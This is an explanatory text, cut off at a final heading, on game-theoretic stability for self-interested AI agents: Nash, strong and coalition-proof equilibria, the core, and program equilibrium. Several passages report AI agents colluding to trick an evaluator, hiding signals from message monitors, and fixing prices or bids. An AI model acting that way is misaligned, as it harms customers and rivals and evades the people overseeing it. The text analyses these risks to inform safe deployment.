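# Group deviations among self-interested AI agents: Nash equilibrium, strong equilibrium and the core

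## Games, Nash equilibrium and what it leaves out

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on everyone's choices. Its best-known standard of stability is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per participant, from which nobody gains by switching alone. The definition does not cover two or more participants switching together, and since the 1950s game theorists have developed stricter standards that do. These standards are now relevant to artificial intelligence because people and companies have begun using software agents to bargain, trade and share resources with agents that serve others.

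Some of this trade has already happened on a small scale. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic describes a week-long marketplace in which its model Claude bought, sold and negotiated for the company's San Francisco staff. Sixty-nine employees took part with $100 each in gift cards, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026). The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human input at any step, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* (2026). Buyer and seller each had their own Claude agent, and a better price for one was a worse price for the other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists social media bots and automated financial traders as further cases, and adds that developers do not currently train language-model agents for strategic dealings with competitors.

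### The parts of a game

Suppose two firms each run an agent that downloads data from the same server. When the server gets busy, each agent can either slow its requests (cooperate) or keep sending them at full speed (defect), without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below give the value of each outcome to the two owners on a scale from 0 to 1, with agent A's owner listed first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
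|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

This table is a complete game in normal form. It has players (the two agents), a finite set of pure strategies for each player (cooperate or defect), and a payoff for each player in every cell. A joint strategy is a list of what every agent does, such as "A cooperates, B defects".

An agent can also randomise by playing a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each of its pure strategies. Its expected payoff is the average over the cells, weighted by how likely each one is. If A and B each toss a private coin to decide, all four cells are equally likely and each agent expects 0.45. If they instead watch the same coin, with A defecting and B cooperating on heads and the reverse on tails, each expects 0.5, because they never both defect. Private coins can't produce this pattern of play, since independent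 randomising that sometimes reaches both of the cells where only one agent defects must sometimes reach the other two as well. The shared coin gives A and B a correlated strategy, which *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) defines for any group of players as a probability distribution over the combinations of their pure strategies. A group with a shared source of randomness therefore has more strategies available than a group without one.

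An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other outcome makes every agent better off. Many textbooks use a stricter version, under which an outcome also fails if some agent could gain without anyone losing. Of the four cells above, only the one where both agents defect is inefficient, because another cell gives both of them 0.6 instead of 0.2. Efficiency is a weak standard, since even the cell that gives A everything and B nothing meets it.

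### What self-interest means for an AI agent

A self-interested agent acts to raise its own payoff, whatever goal its owner or training gave it. The term does not imply malice, because the states of the world an agent prefers can include good things happening to other agents (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009, *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory*, a chapter of their textbook *Multiagent Systems*). An agent that raises money for one hospital is self-interested, and it can still get into a ruinous contest with another hospital's agent.

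The term also does not imply consciousness. A program that selects actions by their expected score fits the definition as well as a person does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, treats words such as "negotiating" and "colluding" as anthropomorphic terms for agents' behaviour. "Cooperate" and "defect" are also anthropomorphic terms.

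It is less clear whether a language-model agent has a fixed payoff function. The classical case for using payoffs is a 1944 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences over outcomes and lotteries between them satisfy a short list of axioms, then there is a numerical utility function whose expected value ranks the options as the agent does. One axiom is transitivity, which requires an agent that likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, to like x at least as much as z.

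Language models satisfy such conditions imperfectly. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested models on 100 "ladders" of seven statements, in which each rung strengthened the feature that made the statement worth choosing. Models chose between every rung and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent chooser should never pick a higher rung less often than a lower one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this standard across the whole ladder in 41.3% of the ladder-and-alternative pairings, or 58.6% when it reasoned first. The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. But the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher in both conditions, so greater scale did not solve the problem.

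*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found much more consistent preferences in the seven models it tested. A single ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted 94.4% of its further choices on average. The researchers then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Blind judges preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8% of its comparisons. So even when a model's stated preferences form a consistent ranking, they may not affect how well it works.

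An agent's judgments of its owner's preferences can also be inconsistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models make numerical judgments of people's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers.

It is therefore safest to read a payoff table for AI agents as the scores that owners or tasks assign, and any equilibrium result holds provided that the agents act to raise those scores. Current models seem to meet this condition in simple games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent language models on four one-round games in which individual gain conflicted with collective gain, and the models defected throughout.

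### Nash equilibrium

Write sᵢ for the strategy of agent i, pure or mixed, s₋ᵢ for the strategies of all the other agents, and uᵢ for agent i's expected payoff. A joint strategy s is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every strategy rᵢ that i could use in place of sᵢ,

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(rᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Each agent's strategy is thus a best response to the others' strategies. The inequality allows ties, so an agent in equilibrium may have other strategies that are just as good. The inequality also compares s only with joint strategies in which exactly one agent's strategy is different.

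A game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other face. If the players can randomise, the game has an equilibrium in which each shows heads half the time, because neither can do better against an opponent who does so. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a more elementary proof.

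The 1951 proof rests on an adjustment rule. Start from any joint strategy s. For each pure strategy a of agent i, let gᵢ(a) be the amount i would gain by switching to a while the others stay put, or zero if i would gain nothing. Then give a the new probability

(sᵢ(a) + gᵢ(a)) / (1 + Σ gᵢ(b)),

where the sum runs over all of i's pure strategies b. The rule moves weight towards choices that would have paid better, and it does so continuously. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule of this kind must leave at least one joint strategy unchanged. Among the pure strategies that agent i uses there, at least one does no better than i's average, so its own g is zero. If any other g were positive, the denominator would exceed 1 and that strategy's probability would shrink, contrary to the assumption that nothing changes. Every g is therefore zero, and no agent can gain by switching alone.

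Nash's theorem concerns agents that randomise independently, but agents can sometimes do better with a shared signal. In an example from Shoham and Leyton-Brown, a couple want to see a film together but prefer different films. In the equilibrium where they randomise separately, each expects a payoff of 2/3. If a coin that both can see picks the film, each expects 1.5, and neither gains by ignoring the coin.

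### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The game between the two downloading agents is a Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when each player gets the most from defecting alone, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. Here those payoffs are 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.

If B cooperates, A gets 1 by defecting and 0.6 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0.2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. More generally, if B cooperates with probability q, A's expected payoff is 0.6q from cooperating and 0.2 + 0.8q from defecting. Defecting therefore yields 0.2 + 0.2q more, which is at least 0.2 for any q. This makes cooperation a strictly dominated strategy, and Nash observed in 1951 that no equilibrium can involve one. The same holds for B, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, in pure or mixed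 strategies.

Mutual defection leaves each agent with a payoff of 0.2. If both switched to cooperation at once, each would get 0.6, so they would rather switch together even though neither would switch alone. Once both were cooperating, however, either could go from 0.6 to 1 by defecting again, gaining as much as it did from the joint switch.

Some joint moves are more stable. In one example from Nash's 1951 paper, two players get 1 each if both choose their first option and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second option is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still gets 0. But both would do better by switching together, and neither would then want to switch back. Nash called this equilibrium "an example of instability" and did not pursue the point in that paper.

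### Binding and self-enforcing agreements

Whether the pair in the Prisoner's Dilemma can keep their 0.6 depends on whether they can make a binding agreement. Non-cooperative models assume that nobody outside the game enforces promises, so an agreement survives only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party still wants to keep it when the time comes to act. Cooperative models assume that agreements can be binding. In Nash's description, the players may talk and form coalitions, which are "enforced by an umpire". The names are misleading, since agents may cooperate in a non-cooperative model and may have sharply opposed interests in a cooperative one. Shoham and Leyton-Brown distinguish the two theories by their unit of analysis, which is the individual in non-cooperative theory and the group in cooperative theory.

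For software agents, the choice of model depends partly on the system around them. If the two downloading agents only exchange promises to slow down, the payoffs don't change and each still does better by defecting. But if the server's operator lets them register their promises and slows down any agent that breaks one, the promises are binding and the agents can get 0.6 each. An analyst can also include the enforcement in the game itself. Nash proposed this in 1951 for negotiation in general, treating every step of the bargaining as a move in a larger non-cooperative game and then looking for that game's equilibria.

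Nash equilibrium leaves out group deviations because Nash's theory assumes that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". This assumption poorly describes agents that can send each other messages. *On Perfectly Coalition-proof Nash Equilibria* makes the same objection about real-life games, where players nearly always have some direct or indirect way to communicate and nobody can stop a group from coordinating.

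Three tests take such groups into account. In all three, a coalition is any group of agents that can coordinate, from a single agent to all of them, and a deviation is a coalition's change of behaviour away from the proposed joint strategy. The core, which Donald Gillies first defined explicitly in the 1950s, comes from cooperative game theory. It is the set of feasible payoff divisions that no coalition can improve on for all its members by acting alone. Strong equilibrium, which dates back to Aumann's *Acceptable points in general cooperative n-person games* (1959), is a joint strategy from which no coalition can deviate so that every member gains while outsiders keep their strategies unchanged. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) introduced coalition-proof equilibrium for agents that can talk freely but cannot make binding agreements. It rules out only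 those profitable deviations that would survive further deviations from within the deviating group.

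## Deciding which groups of AI agents could act together

A set of n agents contains 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty coalitions, or 31 for five agents and more than a billion for thirty. Many of these coalitions could never act together, because their members have no contact or nothing to gain. An assessment therefore starts by listing the coalitions that are feasible in a given deployment. A feasible coalition needs a way to coordinate its members' choices and a joint change of behaviour that benefits them. Depending on the plan, it may also need ways to hold members to the plan and share the proceeds.

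### Contact and prediction

Human groups usually coordinate by talking, and AI agents can exchange messages faster and more cheaply than people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that messages are enough to coordinate agents that want the same outcome. One agent announces what it will do and the rest follow, since none of them gains by lying or by ignoring the announcement. When their interests differ, an agent may have reason to lie, for instance by overstating its need for a shared resource.

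Agents can also coordinate by watching each other. Pricing agents that see their rivals' prices may each conclude that undercutting them doesn't pay. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this tacit collusion and distinguishes it from explicit collusion, in which agents openly discuss their strategy, and from steganographic collusion, in which they hide signals in their wording, bid amounts or timing. Closing a chat channel stops only explicit collusion.

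Copies of one model may be able to act together without exchanging or observing anything, because each can predict the others by asking what it would do itself. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a copy might reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so if it cooperates, both probably will. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1983. The reasoning is controversial because one agent's choice does not cause the other's, but agents that do reason this way can act as a group.

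Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, express the idea with a number b, the probability that when one agent switches strategy, its counterpart makes the same switch. At b = 0, their stability condition is the same as Nash equilibrium's. At b = 1, the agents are exact copies, and the only stable strategies are those that do best when everyone uses them. Suppose the two downloading agents from the previous section both cooperate, and A considers switching to a strategy of defecting on rare occasions. Each defection raises A's payoff from 0.6 to 1, a gain of 0.4. With probability b, B makes the same switch, and each of B's defections lowers A's payoff by 0.6. A benefits from switching only if 0.4 is greater than 0.6b, so cooperation is stable when b is at least two thirds.

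The researchers also told nine models how similar their counterpart was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of them always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80%, but its cooperation rate fell to zero as the score rose further. Some models responded even when the score was a random number. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players.

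Two copies can do well with even less information. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models only that the other players were running the same model. The agents played a single round without messages. In nearly all types of two-player game, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna earned more than the Nash benchmark, which was the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. Smaller models had the most trouble when the players needed to choose different actions, because copies with the same information tend to pick the same one. In nearly all games with four to six agents and three actions each, most models scored below the benchmark. The researchers left the two strongest models out of these larger games to save money, so it is unclear whether those models would also have scored below it.

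A pair of copies therefore belongs on the list even if they can't communicate, at least when both have the same role in the plan. If their roles differ, the copies also need something to tell them apart, such as a number for each agent or the shared coin described earlier.

### A gain to share and a way to pay

A group of agents has reason to deviate only if its members gain, and whether they gain depends on whose payoff the analyst counts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. An analyst who scored each run separately would have ruled this group out.

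Payments make more groups feasible. Suppose a joint change would lower one agent's payoff from 0.5 to 0.3 and raise its partner's from 0.5 to 0.9. The first agent would refuse, but if its partner pays it 0.3, both end up with 0.6. The infrastructure for such payments already exists. Google's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* comes with sample code for purchases an agent makes with no human present. One sample uses x402, a protocol that also lets agents pay other agents automatically, according to Coinbase's *Google Agentic Payments Protocol + x402*.

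Agents with the same owner don't need to pay each other to cooperate, because the owner cares about their total payoff. If a firm runs two bidding agents, it can have one lose on purpose so the other wins at a lower price. Most current multi-agent deployments are teams under a single owner, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, although shared systems with many owners are beginning to appear.

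*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written by the Gradient Institute as the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, makes ownership central. It distinguishes deployments in which one organisation governs every agent, deployments in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. In an open environment, it may be hard to tell who owns which agents. One agent can pose as many (a Sybil attack) and have its false identities vouch for each other, so an apparent coalition of four unrelated agents may be a single participant.

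### Holding members to the plan

If a member would do better by breaking the plan, the group needs a way to enforce it. People use contracts for this, and some commercial promises have a similar effect. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers that promise to match any competitor's price. Undercutting then wins no customers, and each seller does best by charging the monopoly price.

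AI agents can use smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, and reputation systems, which show an agent's record to anyone who might deal with it. A reputation system works only if an agent with a bad record can't return under a new name. *Risks and Controls* recommends both tools as safeguards against dishonest bargaining, but they would also help a cartel discipline its members.

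### Program equilibrium

Software can also make commitments by reading other software. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both downloading agents submit this program, the texts match and each agent gets 0.6. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 0.2. Neither agent can gain by changing only its own program, so the two programs form a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. The idea predates the term, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to papers from 1984 and 1988.

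An agent's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. Tennenholtz also proved that any combination of independently chosen strategies that gives every agent at least its threat point is the outcome of some program equilibrium. In the downloading game, each agent's threat point is 0.2, so programs can sustain unequal outcomes too. For example, A can always cooperate while B defects half the time, which gives A 0.3 and B 0.8.

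These guarantees cover only deviations by a single agent. "Always defect" against "always defect" is also a program equilibrium, since neither agent gains by replacing only its own program. The pair would gain by switching together to the matching programs, and neither would then want to switch back. Because the agents can read each other's code, they can act as a coalition and keep their 0.6 without outside enforcement.

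In games with more players, Tennenholtz's program stores a punishment for each possible deviator. It checks the other programs in a fixed order and punishes the first one whose text has changed. If agents 1 and 2 change their programs together, the remaining agents punish only agent 1. Even that punishment may fail, because it relies on agent 2 taking part.

Matching source code is also fragile because one extra comment is enough to make two otherwise identical programs defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this with programs that look for proofs about each other. Duclaux and colleagues describe one that cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true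 statements, no opponent can exploit this program by defecting against it.

Two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each copy's choice seems to depend on the other's. Let S be the statement that both copies cooperate. If S has a short enough proof, each copy finds it and cooperates, which makes S true. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The full argument uses a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

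Programs can also simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that ends when one of them cooperates outright. With three players, a program that doesn't cooperate outright simulates two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is below one half, this average is greater than 1 and the simulations can multiply without end. The simple version of the method therefore suits pairs better than larger groups.

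Language models can take part in such games because they can write code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found both cooperative and deceptive strategies among the programs that models submitted. But an agent built on a language model can rarely inspect its counterpart in full, and may only be able to send it test questions or learn which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this partial knowledge by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, the agents could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium when they knew more about each other. Which groups can act together therefore depends partly on what the agents can find out about one another.

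### What keeps groups apart

Differences between models can prevent coordination even when all the agents want the same result. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Exchanging messages might have solved the problem, but drivers have little time to negotiate.

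Inconsistent choices also make it hard to keep a group acting together. Members' rankings may change with the wording of a question, or a member may respond to similarity as erratically as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. An analyst shouldn't rely on this obstacle for long, since a newer model may be more consistent.

Operators can also restrict contact between agents. The companion report on agentic risk in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) describes several methods now in use. Anthropic's framework for managed agents limits how many agents can run in a session and how far they can delegate tasks, and keeps each sub-agent's context separate. Tencent Cloud isolates agents from each other at the network level. *Risks and Controls* recommends replacing free text with fixed message formats, which leave less room for explicit collusion. It also warns against training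 agents to avoid detection by a message monitor, because this would encourage them to coordinate in less visible ways. None of these measures stops copies of a model from predicting each other.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Whether a feasible coalition is a problem depends on what the system is for. Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to align their actions. Conflict, which they define broadly, is any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could be made better for some without making it worse for others. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example between sellers who are supposed to compete.

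Nash equilibrium tests only whether an agent could gain by deviating alone, which rules out some miscoordination. If one car moves left and the other right, either could fix the problem by switching alone. But if both follow an inferior convention, neither gains by switching alone, so the outcome passes the test. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is a conflict in this sense, also passes.

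The same table can illustrate collusion if A and B are rival sellers and "cooperate" means keeping prices high. Customers want both to defect, and neither seller gains by raising its price alone. The competitive outcome therefore passes a lone-deviation test, even though the pair would gain by fixing prices. A group test detects that gain, but it doesn't distinguish it from the gain from resolving a conflict, so the analyst has to judge which deviations to prevent.

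Safety tests that examine one agent at a time have a related limitation. Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*, warns that safe agents do not necessarily form a safe system. Official bodies increasingly agree. Singapore's companion report makes "multi-agent stability" a separate principle. It notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats multi-agent threats as a distinct risk, and that the Chinese standards committee TC260 lists deadlocks and overloaded resources as dangers.

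Most of this guidance concerns errors that spread from agent to agent. The companion report's controls are for compromised, misused or malfunctioning agents, and the report does not cover agents that work as designed but pursue misaligned goals. More research may follow, since Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint funding call of up to $10 million in June.

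### Agents that never settle

Stability tests check for some kind of equilibrium, but real agents may never reach one. Axtell (2002), in *Non-Cooperative Dynamics of Multi-Agent Teams*, argued this using a model in which self-interested agents form teams when they benefit from doing so. The model always has exactly one Nash equilibrium, but free riding can make it unstable. A member that shares the team's output receives only part of the return on its own effort, so it has an incentive to do less. In simulations, some teams lasted a long time and others soon broke up. In large populations, the overall pattern of teams held steady even though individual agents kept adapting. Axtell concluded that equilibrium among individual agents is hard to justify as an assumption and unlikely to be a useful design goal.

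Axtell's simulations give a good reason not to treat a stability test as a forecast. Agents may never reach an arrangement that passes, and they may drift away from one if they are still learning. The test can still show whether some feasible group would gain by leaving a proposed arrangement. If one would, the proposal has a weakness, whether or not the agents would later settle on something else. The simulations also give a reason to consider short-lived groups, since a team can break an agreement even if it lasts only an hour.

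### Listing the feasible coalitions

The following steps produce a list for a particular deployment.

1. Record each agent's owner, model and permissions. If the owners of several accounts are unknown, allow for the possibility that they are the same.
2. For each pair, record whether the agents share an owner or a model, exchange messages, observe each other's actions or read each other's code. Keep every single agent, and every group whose members such links connect, even if some are in touch only through an intermediary.
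3. Remove a group only if no joint change could benefit all its members, as when one member's gain always equals another's loss. If the members can pay each other or have the same owner, consider their total payoff instead.
4. Note what could hold each group to a plan, such as a contract, readable code, future dealings or a common owner. Keep groups that have none of these, because some plans need no enforcement.
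5. Remove groups that the operator's restrictions reliably block, and keep doubtful ones. In the tests for strong equilibrium and the core, an extra coalition can only make the test stricter, whereas a missing one can let a weak arrangement pass. Coalition-proof equilibrium is an exception, since an extra small group may undo a larger group's plan.

In a hypothetical auction, five agents each submit one sealed bid for a freight contract, and any group of them would gain by bidding less aggressively. P and Q belong to the same firm. R and S belong to two other firms but run the same model, while T has its own owner and a different model. If P, Q, R and S can exchange free-form messages and T cannot, the first four can form 15 coalitions, counting single agents, and T can deviate only by itself. This allows 16 of the 31 possible coalitions. If the operator then replaces the messages with fixed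 forms that leave no room for signals, seven remain: the five single agents, P with Q, because their owner can set both bids, and R with S, because they can predict each other.

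## Testing a joint strategy against every group

The most direct way to test a joint strategy against groups is to extend the Nash condition from single agents to coalitions. Aumann's strong equilibrium does this for every coalition, whether or not its members could act together. An analyst who has listed the feasible coalitions can limit the test to those. Laraki (2014), in *Coalitional Nash Equilibria*, calls a joint strategy that passes this restricted test a coalitional equilibrium. A coalitional equilibrium is the same as a Nash equilibrium if the list contains only single agents, and the same as a strong equilibrium if it contains every coalition.

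### The test as a procedure

Let S be a coalition, rₛ a set of new strategies for its members, and s₋ₛ the strategies of everyone outside it. A joint strategy s is a strong equilibrium if no coalition S has an rₛ such that

uᵢ(rₛ, s₋ₛ) > uᵢ(s) for every member i of S.

The definition translates into four steps.

1. Pick a coalition and hold the outsiders' strategies fixed.
2. Go through the joint changes its members could make, including those in which some members keep their old strategies.
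3. If any change raises every member's payoff, stop, because s has failed.
4. Otherwise move on to the next coalition. If all 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions pass, s is a strong equilibrium.

*Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015) repeats these steps for each pure joint strategy, which either finds one that passes or shows that none does. With many agents, the full search takes a lot of computation.

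When S has one member, the test is the Nash condition, so every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. When S contains every agent, s passes only if no other joint strategy makes every agent better off, so every strong equilibrium is also Pareto-efficient in this sense. Two-agent games have no other coalitions, so their strong equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria that are Pareto-efficient among all joint strategies.

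With three or more agents, a joint strategy can withstand deviations by any single agent and by the whole group, yet fail against a group of intermediate size. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, has an example in which each player chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, everyone gets a payoff of 1. If exactly two players choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. In all other cases everyone gets nothing. Suppose three players all choose 0. Nobody gains by switching alone, and no outcome is better for all three, but any two can double their payoff by switching together, which leaves the third with nothing.

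This game has strong equilibria, but they are the outcomes in which two players get 2 and the third gets nothing, so passing the test is no evidence that an outcome is fair. These outcomes pass because the two players who get 2 already have the highest payoff in the game. No coalition that includes either of them can benefit all its members, and the third player can't gain alone.

### A three-agent example

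Three agents with different owners exchange data. Each can adopt a joint protocol, J, or keep its own protocol, O. An agent that adopts J gets a payoff of 3 if at least two agents adopt it and 0 otherwise. An agent that keeps O always gets 1. The table shows the results of all seven checks for two proposals, "everyone keeps O" (all-O) and "everyone adopts J" (all-J).

| Coalition | Deviating from all-O | Deviating from all-J |
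|---|---|---|
| Any one agent (3 checks) | Switching to J pays 0 instead of 1 | Switching to O pays 1 instead of 3 |
| Any two agents (3 checks) | If both switch to J, each gets 3 instead of 1 | Any member that switches to O gets 1 instead of 3 |
| All three agents (1 check) | If all switch to J, each gets 3 instead of 1 | Any member that switches to O gets 1 instead of 3 |

All-O passes the three single-agent checks, which makes it a Nash equilibrium, but it fails the other four. All-J passes all seven because it gives every agent 3, the highest payoff in the game.

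No other joint strategy passes. If two agents use J and one uses O, the third gains by switching to J. If only one uses J, it gains by switching to O. The game also has a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, in which each agent adopts J with a probability of about 0.18 and has an expected payoff of 1, but any pair would gain by adopting J for certain.

When the proposal and the deviations are all pure strategies, an analyst can go through the payoff table cell by cell instead of going through the coalitions. For each cell other than the proposal, the analyst only needs to check whether all the agents whose choices differ from the proposal would gain. Larger coalitions need no separate check, because if all their members gain, so do the members that changed their choices. In this game, this method takes seven comparisons, whereas checking every option of every coalition takes 19.

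The test holds outsiders' strategies fixed even when they would want to react. If all three agents play O and two switch to J, the third still gets 1 from O but would get 3 by switching too. Its switch would not hurt the pair. In other games, an outsider's response could eliminate the coalition's gain, but the deviation would still count against the proposal.

### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium

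A strong equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium, and the only Nash equilibrium in the downloading game is mutual defection. Both players gain by switching to cooperation together, so the game has no strong equilibrium.

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) prove in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* that a shared signal doesn't help for the same payoffs. If the signal ever tells an agent to cooperate, that agent gains by defecting instead, and if it never does, the pair gains by cooperating. Liu et al. attribute the failure to conflicting objectives, because any joint strategy from which no single agent gains by deviating is one from which the pair does, and vice versa.

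The pair's switch to cooperation counts as a deviation even though each member would then want to defect again, because strong equilibrium doesn't require that members would stick to a group deviation. Every joint strategy in a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore fails the test, so an analyst can't use it to choose between them.

### Gain for all members or only for some

The definition above counts a deviation only if every member gains. A broader definition counts any deviation that benefits at least one member and harms none. A joint strategy is a super strong equilibrium if no group has such a deviation.

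*Structured Coalitions in Resource Selection Games* (Feldman and Tennenholtz, 2010) gives a case where the verdict depends on this choice. Three agents choose between two identical servers, and each agent's cost is the number of agents on its server. Suppose agents 1 and 2 use the first server and agent 3 uses the second, so their costs are 2, 2 and 1. If agent 1 moves to the second server, its own cost stays at 2, agent 2's falls to 1 and agent 3's rises to 2. Agents 1 and 2 have no profitable deviation under the strict definition, because agent 1 gains nothing, but this move counts as one under the alternative. The same move is available whenever two agents share a server, and if all three share one, any of them gains by leaving. The game therefore has strong equilibria in pure strategies but no super strong ones. The shortcut through the payoff table also stops working, because the only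 member that gains here is the one that doesn't move.

The alternative definition makes more sense when agents can reward each other. If agent 2 pays agent 1 a small part of its saving, both gain, and the deviation counts under either definition. Repeating the game can have the same effect. If agents 1 and 2 take turns moving to the second server over two rounds, each pays 3 in total instead of 4. Feldman and Tennenholtz show that some games of this kind have a strong equilibrium when played once but none when played repeatedly.

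They also found that fixed teams can restore stability. If only whole teams can deviate, a super strong equilibrium exists for every division of the agents into teams, provided that the servers are identical and their costs rise with each extra user. In the example, if agents 1 and 2 form a team, they can take one server each. Agent 3 then has a cost of 2 wherever it goes, and the team can't lower one member's cost without raising the other's. This version of the test fits agents whose owner controls all their moves, but not a team whose members can act alone, since it doesn't check whether one of them would gain by doing so.

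### Pure, mixed and correlated deviations

Testing for Nash equilibrium only requires checking each agent's pure strategies, because the payoff from randomising is a weighted average of the payoffs from pure strategies and can't exceed the best of them. Checking pure deviations is not enough for a coalition, which has several payoffs to raise at once. Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm (2013) show this in *Algorithms for Strong Nash Equilibrium with More than Two Agents*, using an example with two agents who have three options each.

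| | B plays x | B plays y | B plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays x** | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **A plays y** | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A plays z** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents play z, each gets 1, and neither gains by switching alone. No cell in the table gives both more than 1, so they can't both gain by switching to other pure strategies together. But if each tosses a private coin to choose between x and y, the four upper-left cells are equally likely and each agent's expected payoff is 2.5. Both playing z is therefore not a strong equilibrium once agents can randomise.

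A shared coin can also change whether a joint strategy is a strong equilibrium. In another of the researchers' games, both agents get 2 if they both play z. If both play x, the first agent gets 5 and the second gets 0, and if both play y, these payoffs are reversed. Any other combination gives them next to nothing. If each agent flips a private coin to choose between x and y, each gets only 1.25 on average. No other independent randomising gives both of them more than 2, so playing z is a strong equilibrium. But if a shared coin picks "both play x" or "both play y", each gets 2.5 on average, so playing z is no longer a strong equilibrium.

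Which deviations to allow depends on what the coalition can do. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz (2006), in *Strong and Correlated Strong Equilibria in Monotone Congestion Games*, argue that agents able to coordinate a joint change can usually toss a joint coin as well. They therefore define a correlated strong equilibrium, which must also survive correlated deviations. Software agents could use any unpredictable number that all the members can see as the coin. Unless the operator can rule out a shared source of randomness, the correlated test is safer, because any joint strategy that passes it also passes the other two tests.

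Strong equilibria in which agents randomise are exceptional. Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2020) proved in *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* that in a two-player game, all the payoff pairs that can occur under a strong equilibrium lie on a straight line, and payoffs seldom line up like this by chance.

### Limiting the size of coalitions

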